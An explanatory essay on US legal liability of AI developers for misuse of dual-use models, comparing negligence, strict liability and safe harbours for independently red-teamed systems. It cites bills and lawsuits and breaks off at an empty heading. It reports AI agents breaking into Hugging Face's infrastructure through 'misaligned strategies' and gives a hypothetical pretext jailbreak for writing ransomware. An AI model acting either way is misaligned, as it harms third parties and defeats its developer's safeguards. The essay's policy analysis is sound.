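# Developer liability for misuse of dual-use AI, and safe harbours for independently tested systems

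## Developer liability for misuse and the safe harbour proposal

Developer liability for misuse is the legal responsibility of a company that trains and releases an AI model for harm that someone else does with it. It matters most for dual-use systems, whose useful abilities, such as helping with biology or coding, can also be used to cause serious harm. Several proposals in the United States would set this liability by statute. Some of them include a safe harbour, a provision that reduces or removes liability for those who meet stated conditions, in this case developers whose systems have passed independent tests.

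An invented case can introduce the remaining terms. A criminal takes out an ordinary subscription to a general-purpose model. He tells it that he is testing the defences of his own company's network, and over a weekend it helps him break into a hospital's computers and write the program that locks them. The hospital turns ambulances away for nine days. One patient dies on the longer drive to another hospital, and the hospital that was attacked estimates its own losses at $20 million. Whether or not the police catch the criminal, he is almost certainly judgment-proof, meaning that he could not pay the damages he owes, so the hospital sues the developer.

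This kind of misuse has reportedly already happened. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, is the fullest treatment of the subject. It cites a Bloomberg report of a hacker who used Anthropic's model Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data.

### What the hospital would have to prove

The hospital's claim is in tort, the law of civil wrongs, other than breach of contract, for which an injured person can sue for damages. The hospital has no contract with the developer, but it does not need one, because a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). The usual claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. To win, the hospital must show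 that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind for which courts award damages.

Damage is the easiest of the four elements to prove, though some of the $20 million may not be recoverable. Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. Ramakrishnan notes that it covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, so the dead patient's family may have a stronger claim than the hospital has for nine days of cancelled operations.

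Testing helps show whether the developer breached its duty of care. Before release, the developer probably carried out red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system produce harmful results. It also built a safety architecture around and inside the model: training that teaches the model to refuse, filters, account monitoring, access limits, and security for the weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). The hospital's lawyers will want the test reports. If testers got the model to break into a network by telling it the same story about their own company, and the developer released it unchanged, the hospital is in a strong position. The developer is in a strong position if several teams tried that story and failed. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a departure from the industry's safety practices as strong evidence of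 negligence, while compliance with regulations helps a defendant without settling the matter.

But the hospital could lose before any jury saw a test report, because the judge decides whether the developer owed it a duty. Many ordinary businesses make other people's misconduct possible. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, gives the example of car dealers, who can foresee that some buyers will drive badly. Courts have nevertheless ruled that dealers have no duty to find out whether a customer holds a valid licence. Ramakrishnan, who quotes the passage, imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to empty a stranger's crypto wallet. He finds it highly implausible that the developer should be liable simply because it released the model. The hospital would answer that a car dealer cannot supervise a buyer's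 driving. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch what customers do with it and cut them off, and it loses that power only if it publishes the weights for anyone to download.

The hospital must also prove causation, by showing that the attack would not have happened, or would have done less damage, if the developer had taken proper care. But the criminal could perhaps have managed with a rival's model or a human accomplice. The hospital must also first discover that he used a model at all. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved.

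The larger obstacle to holding a developer liable is that a stranger's deliberate crime can count as an intervening cause, which breaks the legal chain between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI warned the US Senate, in *AI Insight Forum* (2023), that courts may treat malicious users' actions this way, leaving victims to recover what they can from small, hostile actors with little money. Under the modern trend, which is more favourable to plaintiffs, the crime breaks the chain only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Many developers have publicly acknowledged that criminals might misuse their models, which makes it harder for them to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. But foreseeability is a flexible standard, and courts have sometimes shielded gun manufacturers from suits over misuse that anyone could foresee. Tort law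 also differs by state, so one hospital might get its case to a jury while another in a neighbouring state could not.

### Standards of liability, and misuse as distinct from malfunction

Negligence depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, while strict liability makes the defendant pay for the harm regardless. Under strict liability, the hospital would still have to prove causation and damage but not breach, so the red-team reports would matter much less. Courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. They are reluctant to add to the list, and they typically decline to apply the rule to a dangerous object once the maker has sold it. Anyone who wants strict liability for AI misuse therefore has good reason to ask a legislature for it.

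Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm that a defective product causes. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules that varies considerably by state, despite its reputation for strictness. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 federal bill, includes a negligence-like rule. Under the text on congress.wiki, a person who alleges a defective design would ordinarily have to prove that the developer could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. The hospital might point to a filter that a competitor already used. Under present law, it would first have to persuade the court that a model is a product rather than a service, a question no state court has clearly resolved for software.

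The discussion so far concerns misuse, in which someone other than the developer uses a system to cause harm, rather than malfunction, in which the system itself fails. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for storing and sharing code. Senators discussed the episode at a hearing that Krishnan describes in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026). OpenAI said its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", as quoted in Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). If those agents had locked the hospital's computers, there would be no criminal for the developer to blame, and the hard part of the causation argument would disappear. Ramakrishnan would go further and let a plaintiff who proves a clear malfunction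 reach the jury without other evidence of carelessness.

The line between malfunction and misuse is not always clear. One of his suggested tests for a malfunction is whether the model behaved contrary to the developer's specific intentions, and a model that a criminal has jailbroken arguably meets that test. The distinction still matters, because several of the bills that people describe as making AI companies liable deal mostly with malfunction and would do little or nothing for a hospital attacked by a person using AI.

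### The proposal and its four questions

Under the general safe harbour proposal, a legislature sets the developer's liability for misuse by statute, so that the hospital need not wait for the courts to work out duty and intervening causes. The same statute protects a developer whose system passed independent red-teaming. In 2023 Arnold suggested a narrower version, in which developers would be strictly liable for the malicious use of stolen or openly published weights, and Congress could also give them a right to apply for a safe harbour. The general proposal leaves almost all the details open, and any bill has to answer four questions.

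1. Which harms does it cover?
2. Which evidence earns the protection?
3. Who judges that evidence?
4. How much protection does it buy?

Depending on which harms it covers, a safe harbour can have the odd result of protecting a developer from liability for a catastrophe but not for a smaller attack. SB 3444, which a state senator introduced in Illinois in February 2026, would protect developers against liability for "critical harms". According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the term covers events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, events that do $1 billion or more of damage to property, and cases in which somebody uses AI to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The hospital attack, with one death and $20 million in losses, falls far below these thresholds, so the developer would face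 the ordinary law of negligence. If the same attack had killed a hundred patients, the developer could have claimed the bill's protection. Arnold also set certain harms apart, but to increase liability, and proposed strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from the same four kinds of weapon.

"Passed independent red-teaming" is a more demanding condition than most existing bills contain. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444 protects a developer that did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and that published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website. Agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements would also count as publication, as would certain agreements with a federal agency. The RISE Act, a federal bill whose text the Office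 of Senator Lummis has published, offers developers immunity for errors that their products generate. It also relies on documents, including a "model card", which the version on congress.wiki defines as a public technical description of such things as evaluation methods, limitations and risk mitigations. A statute that rewards publication gives the public useful information, but it does not make protection depend on test results, since a developer can describe its tests accurately and in full even if the model did badly on them.

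The developer, a government agency, a court after the event, or a private body could judge the evidence. The private body is usually an independent verification organisation, which the government licenses to assess developers against safety standards. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a scheme, promoted by the group Fathom, in which companies would opt into certification by such an organisation to show that they meet a heightened standard of care in some area of risk. In exchange, they would receive some protection from liability. California's SB 813 would have created this scheme, but it did not pass in the 2025 session.

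Safe harbours differ in how much they would protect the developer from the hospital's $20 million claim. Full immunity would end the suit, and the hospital would recover nothing. A cap of, say, $5 million would let the hospital win but leave it $15 million short. An affirmative defence would defeat the claim if the developer proved that its system had passed, and perhaps also that the testers had examined the version the criminal used. A rebuttable presumption would require the court to conclude that a developer with a pass had taken reasonable care, unless the hospital proved otherwise. The hospital could still recover the full sum by showing, for instance, that the testers never tried the criminal's trick.

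A presumption of care may protect developers less than it seems to. In a negligence suit the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption changes little unless the statute also requires unusually strong proof to overcome it. It would help developers far more under a statute that otherwise required them to prove their own care.

These devices are all forms of evidence-sensitive liability, in which specified evidence of testing or safeguards changes the liability by a set amount or shifts the burden of proof. The alternative is uniform liability, which applies the same rule to every developer and gives testing or certification no legal effect fixed in advance. Ordinary negligence is uniform in this sense because, although a jury may consider a red-team report, no rule sets in advance how much a passing result counts. Strict liability is also uniform. The Future of Life Institute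 (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has written a model strict-liability bill for developers of the most capable ("frontier") models. The bill would allow class actions, void any contract that forces others to cover the developer's losses, and leave existing negligence and product claims in place.

In AI policy, "safe harbour" also means legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, discusses both kinds.

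### US law in late 2026

No American statute appears to settle who pays for large-scale misuse of an AI model. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to developers, and that how far it extends to misuse is uncertain. The first substantial group of suits, against OpenAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies, mostly concerns what chatbots said to vulnerable users. State legislatures have addressed related issues. California bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously and lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Both California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

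Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The three main bills on frontier AI were still proposals on 4 December, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them. The SAFE AI Act has the most ambitious liability provisions of the three, but they cover malfunction, meaning unintended actions that models take against third parties, rather than misuse. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, also concerns harm by the developers' agents (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's broader discussion draft would open developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI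 Liability*, 2026). It would also treat a deployer (a company that builds a model into its own service) as a developer if the deployer intentionally misused the product.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, is the federal bill closest to the hospital's case. It would make developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards against hacking when they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack. Hawley's examples include an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Because the standard is reasonableness, a court would still have to decide what a clean red-team report proves.

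Lawmakers and scholars have taken five main positions on what should fill the gap:

- Developers should pay for serious misuse whatever precautions they took.
- Courts should decide case by case whether a developer took reasonable care, and should weigh test results as they weigh any other evidence.
- Developers should bear little or no liability for misuse, which should fall on the people who misuse a model or who build particular products from it.
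- Developers that an independent body has certified should receive protection from some lawsuits, as the policy writer Dean Ball has proposed.
- Independent review should be compulsory, and passing it should give a developer no protection from suit.

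## The case for liability whatever precautions were taken

People who think developers should be liable regardless of the care they took usually start from the law of abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting rock with dynamite. The Restatement (Third) sets two conditions for strict liability of this kind. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

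Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks frontier AI meets both conditions. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), he argues that training models at that scale is clearly not common usage, and that nobody knows how to make the most capable ones safe. Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School made a similar case after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), he writes that guardrails on such complex systems are bound to be imperfect.

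### Weil's argument

Weil starts from the premise that outsiders bear much of the risk. A subscriber who dislikes how a model behaves can cancel, but the hospital in the earlier example was never a customer. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to charge whoever creates it. A tax does this well for carbon emissions, because the damage from a tonne is fairly easy to estimate, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that with AI, nobody can say in advance how much risk a given release adds, but victims can often trace harm to a particular system. He therefore prefers holding developers liable after harm occurs to taxing them in advance.

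Weil doubts that negligence law is adequate, because courts ask narrow questions about care. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether he needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Weil expects courts to take the same approach in AI cases. Suppose a developer carries out all the standard red-teaming before release, and someone then jailbreaks the model and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that their safeguards were unlikely to hold.

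Negligence also requires the plaintiff to name the precaution that the developer should have taken. That is difficult when the safety problem is unsolved, and almost impossible when nobody had thought of a better safeguard at the time. Even a plaintiff who can point to a missing test must show that running it would have prevented the injury. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) attributes the difficulty to secrecy, because developers hold the evidence about their design and safety choices. Under strict liability, the court does not need to know which precautions were feasible. The developer, which knows most about that, decides how much to spend on safety and pays for any harm its precautions fail to prevent.

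Some harms are too large for any company to pay for, and the worst might leave no working court to award damages. Weil would therefore have courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a smaller accident reveals the risk of such a harm. His example is an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial by deceiving and coercing them. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would receive a further $20 million.

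This sum gives the right incentive only if a system that dangerous nearly always causes a smaller accident first. If only one in ten such systems did, the developer would pay $200 million on average for running a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be ten times larger. Weil accepts the general point, writing that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the most that anyone can insure, but with only ten they probably cannot deter the most extreme risks. Courts would also have to change their practice, because they normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. Weil would also make insurance compulsory, with minimum cover that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities.

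The drug trial is a case of malfunction, though, and malfunction is also the main subject of the legislation Weil has worked on. He helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which he defends in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). The bill would make a developer liable when its model does something that would be a tort if a human did it, as long as neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the conduct. It would not help the hospital, because the criminal intended the attack. For misuse, Weil relies on the broader claim that frontier development is abnormally dangerous.

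### Why a safe harbour looks like a mistake

Suppose a developer expects criminals to use its model in ten attacks like the one on the hospital each year, each causing $20 million in damage. A round of red-teaming costs $3 million and would let the developer block one of the ten. If it has to pay for the damage from every attack, it will fund that round without any other incentive, and will keep funding more until another round would cost more than it saves.

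Now suppose that a statute frees the developer from liability once its system passes an independent test, and the system passes after the first round. A second round would still cost $3 million and prevent $20 million of harm, but strangers would get the whole benefit, so the developer has a financial reason to stop. A cap on liability weakens the incentive to continue less than full immunity does. If the developer owed at most $5 million per attack, the $3 million round would still pay for itself, though a $6 million round would not.

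Weil made much the same objection to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that did not become law. The bill would have excused developers that reasonably but wrongly concluded that their model could not have certain hazardous capabilities. Weil wanted developers to bear the cost of that mistake, because they understand the risks best. He wanted laboratories to ask what would make their systems safe, rather than "what boxes they have to check". Anthropic had proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and this contributed to the harm. Weil replied that the best practices may not be good enough. Even with every known safeguard in place, a developer might have good reason not to release a model that can help with a bioweapon.

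This reasoning depends on two doubtful assumptions, that the developer expects to pay in full and that a bad test result won't add to what it owes. Some supporters of strict liability also accept safe harbours. Arnold's proposal for stolen and published weights combined the two, partly because even very careful security sometimes fails. He also pointed out that if strict liability covered only theft, developers would have a reason to publish their weights, because published weights can't be stolen.

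### The Future of Life Institute's bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for states. It would designate developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, so courts would not have to apply the Restatement's conditions. It covers developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. Passing a red-team test would not affect their liability.

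The institute's bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Illinois's SB 3444 sets almost the same thresholds for deaths and property damage, but it would protect qualifying developers from liability for harm above them. The institute's bill also adds up the deaths from all of a developer's models over twelve months, so a series of small incidents could count as catastrophic harm.

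The hospital would have its best chance under the infrastructure provision, which includes assets whose disruption would have a debilitating impact on a state's public health. Nine days of trouble at one hospital may not meet that test. Otherwise, the dead patient's family could sue under the bill only if the developer's models had contributed to at least 99 other deaths within a year, or if the damage had crossed another threshold.

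The drafters clearly had misuse in mind, since the institute's summary gives help with a bioweapon as an example. But the model must still have "caused" the harm, and no clause deals with deliberate crimes by users, so a developer could argue that the criminal's act broke the chain of causation. That argument would be harder to make about published weights, because anyone who released them would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment of the model, or of a model derived from it, within five years.

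Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible developers and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. Suppose one company publishes a model's weights and a second frontier developer retrains it to be better at hacking. If the second company goes bankrupt after a catastrophic attack, the first may have to pay everything. Deployers, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users would have no liability under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them.

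The bill would also void clauses that force victims into arbitration. Its ban on contracts that make others cover a developer's losses would, if read literally, include ordinary liability insurance. This is probably an oversight, since the drafters' findings mention only contracts with downstream firms. A legislature would still have to correct it before adding the compulsory insurance that Weil wants.

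### Why courts are unlikely to get there alone

Without a statute, the doctrine is poorly suited to misuse. Ramakrishnan finds that it covers the person who blasts with dynamite but generally not the shop that sold the dynamite. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms*, a 1985 case about a gun, an Oregon court held that the danger must come from the activity itself rather than from someone's improper use of the product.

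Under this rule, a developer that runs its model on its own servers is more like a blaster who takes orders from strangers than a shop that sells dynamite, because the dangerous work happens on its own computers. A developer that publishes its weights is much more like the shop. If courts extended the doctrine along these lines, they would be harder on the first developer, which can still monitor its users and cut them off.

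Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make it harder to call frontier development uncommon. Weil himself said in *Liability for AI Harms*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that judges will find it strange to treat a kind of software development like blasting, and that he does not expect them to do it by default. Porcaro adds that the doctrine has traditionally dealt with injuries and property damage, and that judges would have to stretch it to cover stolen data or money. A legislature could remove all of these obstacles, so the more important question is whether it should.

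### Benefits that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, though they receive only part of the benefit. One of his examples is the coding tutor whose pupil learns enough to rob a crypto wallet. Another is a model that makes it much easier to send e-mail in bulk, so that a criminal can spread malware to far more computers. Under a general rule of strict liability the developer would pay in both cases, even though teaching programming and sending e-mail are useful and most of the benefit goes to others. He thinks the problem is worse for general-purpose models than for specialised ones, because the developer has to foresee, and insure against, a far wider range of misuse.

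Weil replies that if society wants more of these benefits, it should pay for them with grants, tax credits or prizes. He argues that excusing developers from liability for some of the harm they cause is also a badly targeted subsidy. Steven Shavell, an economist of law whom Ramakrishnan quotes, likewise holds that the right response in principle is to combine strict liability with subsidies.

Ramakrishnan's reply concerns how the model handles a particular request. Suppose 1,000 people ask it for a script that probes a network for weaknesses. Of these, 999 are checking their own systems, and the script is worth $2,000 to each of them. The other person uses it to do $1 million of damage. Society gains about $1 million if the model answers everybody. The developer, however, earns only 50 cents per request, or $500 in all, and under strict liability would owe the full $1 million. It therefore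 trains the model to refuse. A government grant of $100 million for beneficial AI would not change that decision, because the developer receives the grant whether or not the model answers. Only a subsidy for answering this kind of request would change it, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any agency could set such payments for everything a general-purpose model does.

This is a persuasive objection to broad strict liability, but it assumes that the developer cannot charge for the risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects customers to bear some of the cost through higher prices. A legitimate user who gains $2,000 from the script might well pay the extra $1,000 or so that would cover the expected damage. The developer could also check who is asking, as OpenAI already does by letting users verify their identity to get access for high-risk cybersecurity work. Strict liability would make such schemes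 more attractive than blanket refusal. Neither remedy works for openly published weights, because the developer has no customer to charge or check. Both also fail when the benefit goes to third parties, such as the patients of a hospital that used the script to find and fix a weakness.

A legislature could avoid some of the difficulty by limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and leaving e-mail and programming lessons to negligence law. Ramakrishnan answers that the line is hard to draw. If the rule covers the ability to attack a power grid without human help, it is unclear whether it should also cover the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. He thinks any sensible answer would depend on how much risk each ability creates and what justifies releasing it, which courts already weigh in negligence cases. He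 adds that a model that helps some attackers may help defenders more, and that this benefit would not count under strict liability.

The Future of Life Institute's bill mostly avoids the line-drawing problem by making strict liability depend on the size of the harm. The developer of the coding tutor would not be strictly liable for an emptied wallet, but could be if a pupil used the same lessons to bring down a power grid. The threshold should reduce the incentive to refuse ordinary requests, because very few of them could lead to a catastrophe. That incentive would remain in fields like network security, where a useful answer could occasionally lead to one.

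### Whether negligence can reach the decision to release

Economists distinguish how carefully someone does something from how much of it he does. A truck driver who takes a long, scenic route to the shop puts more pedestrians at risk than one who goes straight there. If he drives well, few courts would call the detour negligent. Under strict liability he pays for any accident he causes, so he has a reason to take the detour only when it is worth the added risk.

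A developer makes the equivalent choice when it decides whether to release a model, and to how many people. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models with identical safeguards, and one has ten times as many customers. That company can expect roughly ten times as much misuse. If the safeguards were reasonable, neither company pays anything under negligence, but under strict liability the larger one pays about ten times as much as the smaller. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026), a manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil applies the point to harms that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. He argues that a developer would not be liable for these harms under negligence, because a court cannot identify any precaution that the developer should have taken.

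Ramakrishnan thinks this misdescribes the law, because releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Courts have said the same about other products and activities. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid wrote that if cricket cannot be played somewhere without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. Juries also receive broad instructions about reasonable care that omit the economists' distinction. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead claim that they took reasonable precautions,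 as OpenAI did when a teenager's family sued it over his suicide.

Ramakrishnan's argument is more convincing for malfunction. If a model steals money on its own initiative, a jury is unlikely to excuse the developer because it could not have prevented the theft. Weil's point is stronger for misuse. The drug in *Lance* was allegedly too harmful for anyone, whereas a dual-use model is useful to nearly everyone, so releasing it is much easier to defend. Judges have also been willing to rule that the seller of an ordinary product owes no duty to people its customers harm, and Ramakrishnan himself thinks they may often need to do the same in misuse cases against developers. If they do, no jury will consider whether the developer should have released the model more narrowly, or at all.

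## The case for letting courts judge reasonable care

Supporters of a negligence standard want a court to examine what a developer knew, tested and did, and decide whether it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan defends this position most fully. He wants liability to rest mainly on negligence, but he thinks lawsuits alone are not enough and would add compulsory oversight.

### Why negligence suits general-purpose models

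Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability ignores benefits to other people, and also argues that negligence covers more cases than product liability, which applies only when somebody sells or distributes a product. Suppose an employee steals the weights of an unreleased model and uses the model to kill people. A product claim fails because the developer has not sold or distributed the model. A negligence claim could succeed, because courts sometimes require the holder of something very dangerous to guard against theft. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court recognised such a duty for a holder of anthrax. Product liability also does not apply if a developer lends a model to an outside tester without checking the tester's security, and it almost certainly does not apply if a developer publishes weights with no commercial motive. Stolen and published weights are an obvious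 route to serious misuse, so product liability can supplement negligence but can't replace it.

Negligence also gives developers less reason than strict liability to refuse everyone, because they pay damages only if their decision to answer a request was unjustified. They may still be too cautious, since juries make mistakes and even the winner of a lawsuit has legal bills. Judges can correct for this by ruling that the developer owed no duty, or that no reasonable jury could call its conduct careless. They could do that for programming lessons without doing it for help with pathogens.

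The same rulings could leave the hospital with nothing. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to hold that developers should never be liable for misuse, but he deliberately leaves open how far their duty should extend. He comes closest to an answer in a footnote about a user who kills himself with information from a model. He thinks the family should have some chance of redress if the developer had failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress. The hospital could make a similar argument about a customer who spent a weekend writing ransomware.

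A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness must find out what the company did, and the public may learn about it too. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls, and several studies in which fear of losing their good reputation deterred companies more than damages did.

### The malfunction doctrine

Proving carelessness is expensive, so Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would let a plaintiff reach the jury by proving only that the system clearly malfunctioned. The jury could then find for the plaintiff but would not have to. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

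Courts have long accepted this kind of inference under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a flour dealer's warehouse onto a passer-by, who did not have to show how the dealer had been careless. Ramakrishnan suggests that a malfunction might include behaviour that goes against the developer's specific intentions, that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or that violates clear public expectations of safety. His main examples are a chatbot that encourages a suicide and one that confirms a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him.

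The doctrine would be of limited use to the hospital. The criminal told the model that he was testing his own company's network, and a human consultant who believed him would probably have committed no crime by helping. Public expectations are unclear too, because real security testers make such requests every day. The hospital's best argument would be that the developer had trained the model not to write ransomware. Ramakrishnan would also count the intentions a careful developer would have had, so a company could not escape the doctrine by never forbidding ransomware.

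### Testing as evidence in the chatbot suits

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first major suit of this kind, concerned a 14-year-old who killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot. In 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and held that the chatbot was a product. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that anyone had been careless. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so no jury decided what reasonable testing of a chatbot would have involved. The product ruling is useful to later plaintiffs, but it does not bind other courts.

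*Raine v. OpenAI* shows how plaintiffs use evidence about testing. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of its model GPT-4o to beat a Google release by one day. They say the earlier launch compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Other families have made similar allegations.

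OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reports that the company blamed the boy's improper use of the chatbot and pointed to terms of service that forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. OpenAI also said his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT.

The allegations about testing, if true, would matter even if GPT-4o had passed every test OpenAI ran. A jury in a negligence case can ask how long the testing lasted, what the testers skipped and who objected. A safe harbour that required only that a system pass its tests would make those questions irrelevant.

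### Suits by the victims of a user's crime

In the cases closest to the hospital's, a user harmed somebody else. One of the earliest concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Both estates are suing OpenAI, hers in a California state court and his in a federal court, and both say that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In a procedural ruling in April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the son's case as a duplicate of the mother's (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). On the facts alleged, the malfunction doctrine would take the mother's case to a jury, since a chatbot that confirms such delusions is almost exactly Ramakrishnan's example.

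The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six, involve something closer to pure misuse. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the dead, alleges that ChatGPT told the accused man how to operate weapons and when campus would be most crowded. Gold (2026), in *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the chatbot gave factual answers available in public sources. The family also says that ChatGPT encouraged the man's delusions. The malfunction doctrine would help much more with that allegation than with the one about weapons and crowds.

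OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss these suits. In September it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One widow has told the court that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If the judge agrees that OpenAI had no duty, no jury will consider how it tested or monitored the model.

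That argument is harder to make about the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI's systems had flagged her account about eight months earlier. OpenAI banned the account, but she opened another. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the victims allege that the safety team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders vetoed it. In CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*, the company says it considered a referral but found no credible risk of serious physical harm. Altman has since apologised for not alerting the police.

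Whether OpenAI's judgement was reasonable is the kind of question courts decide in negligence cases. A red-team report from before the model's release would hardly help them, because the alleged mistake was in how the company responded to its own monitoring. A safe harbour that depended only on testing before release would either excuse conduct that nobody had tested or have to exclude that conduct from its protection.

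The choice of court may affect these families as much as the standard of care does. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports a total of 37 claims, all in California. OpenAI wants British Columbia's courts to hear them, arguing that the province's police, schools and gun laws are at issue (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000. The families' lawyers told CityNews that most relatives of a wrongfully killed child in the province can recover nothing (*Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California*, 2026).

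### Bills that would write reasonable care into statute

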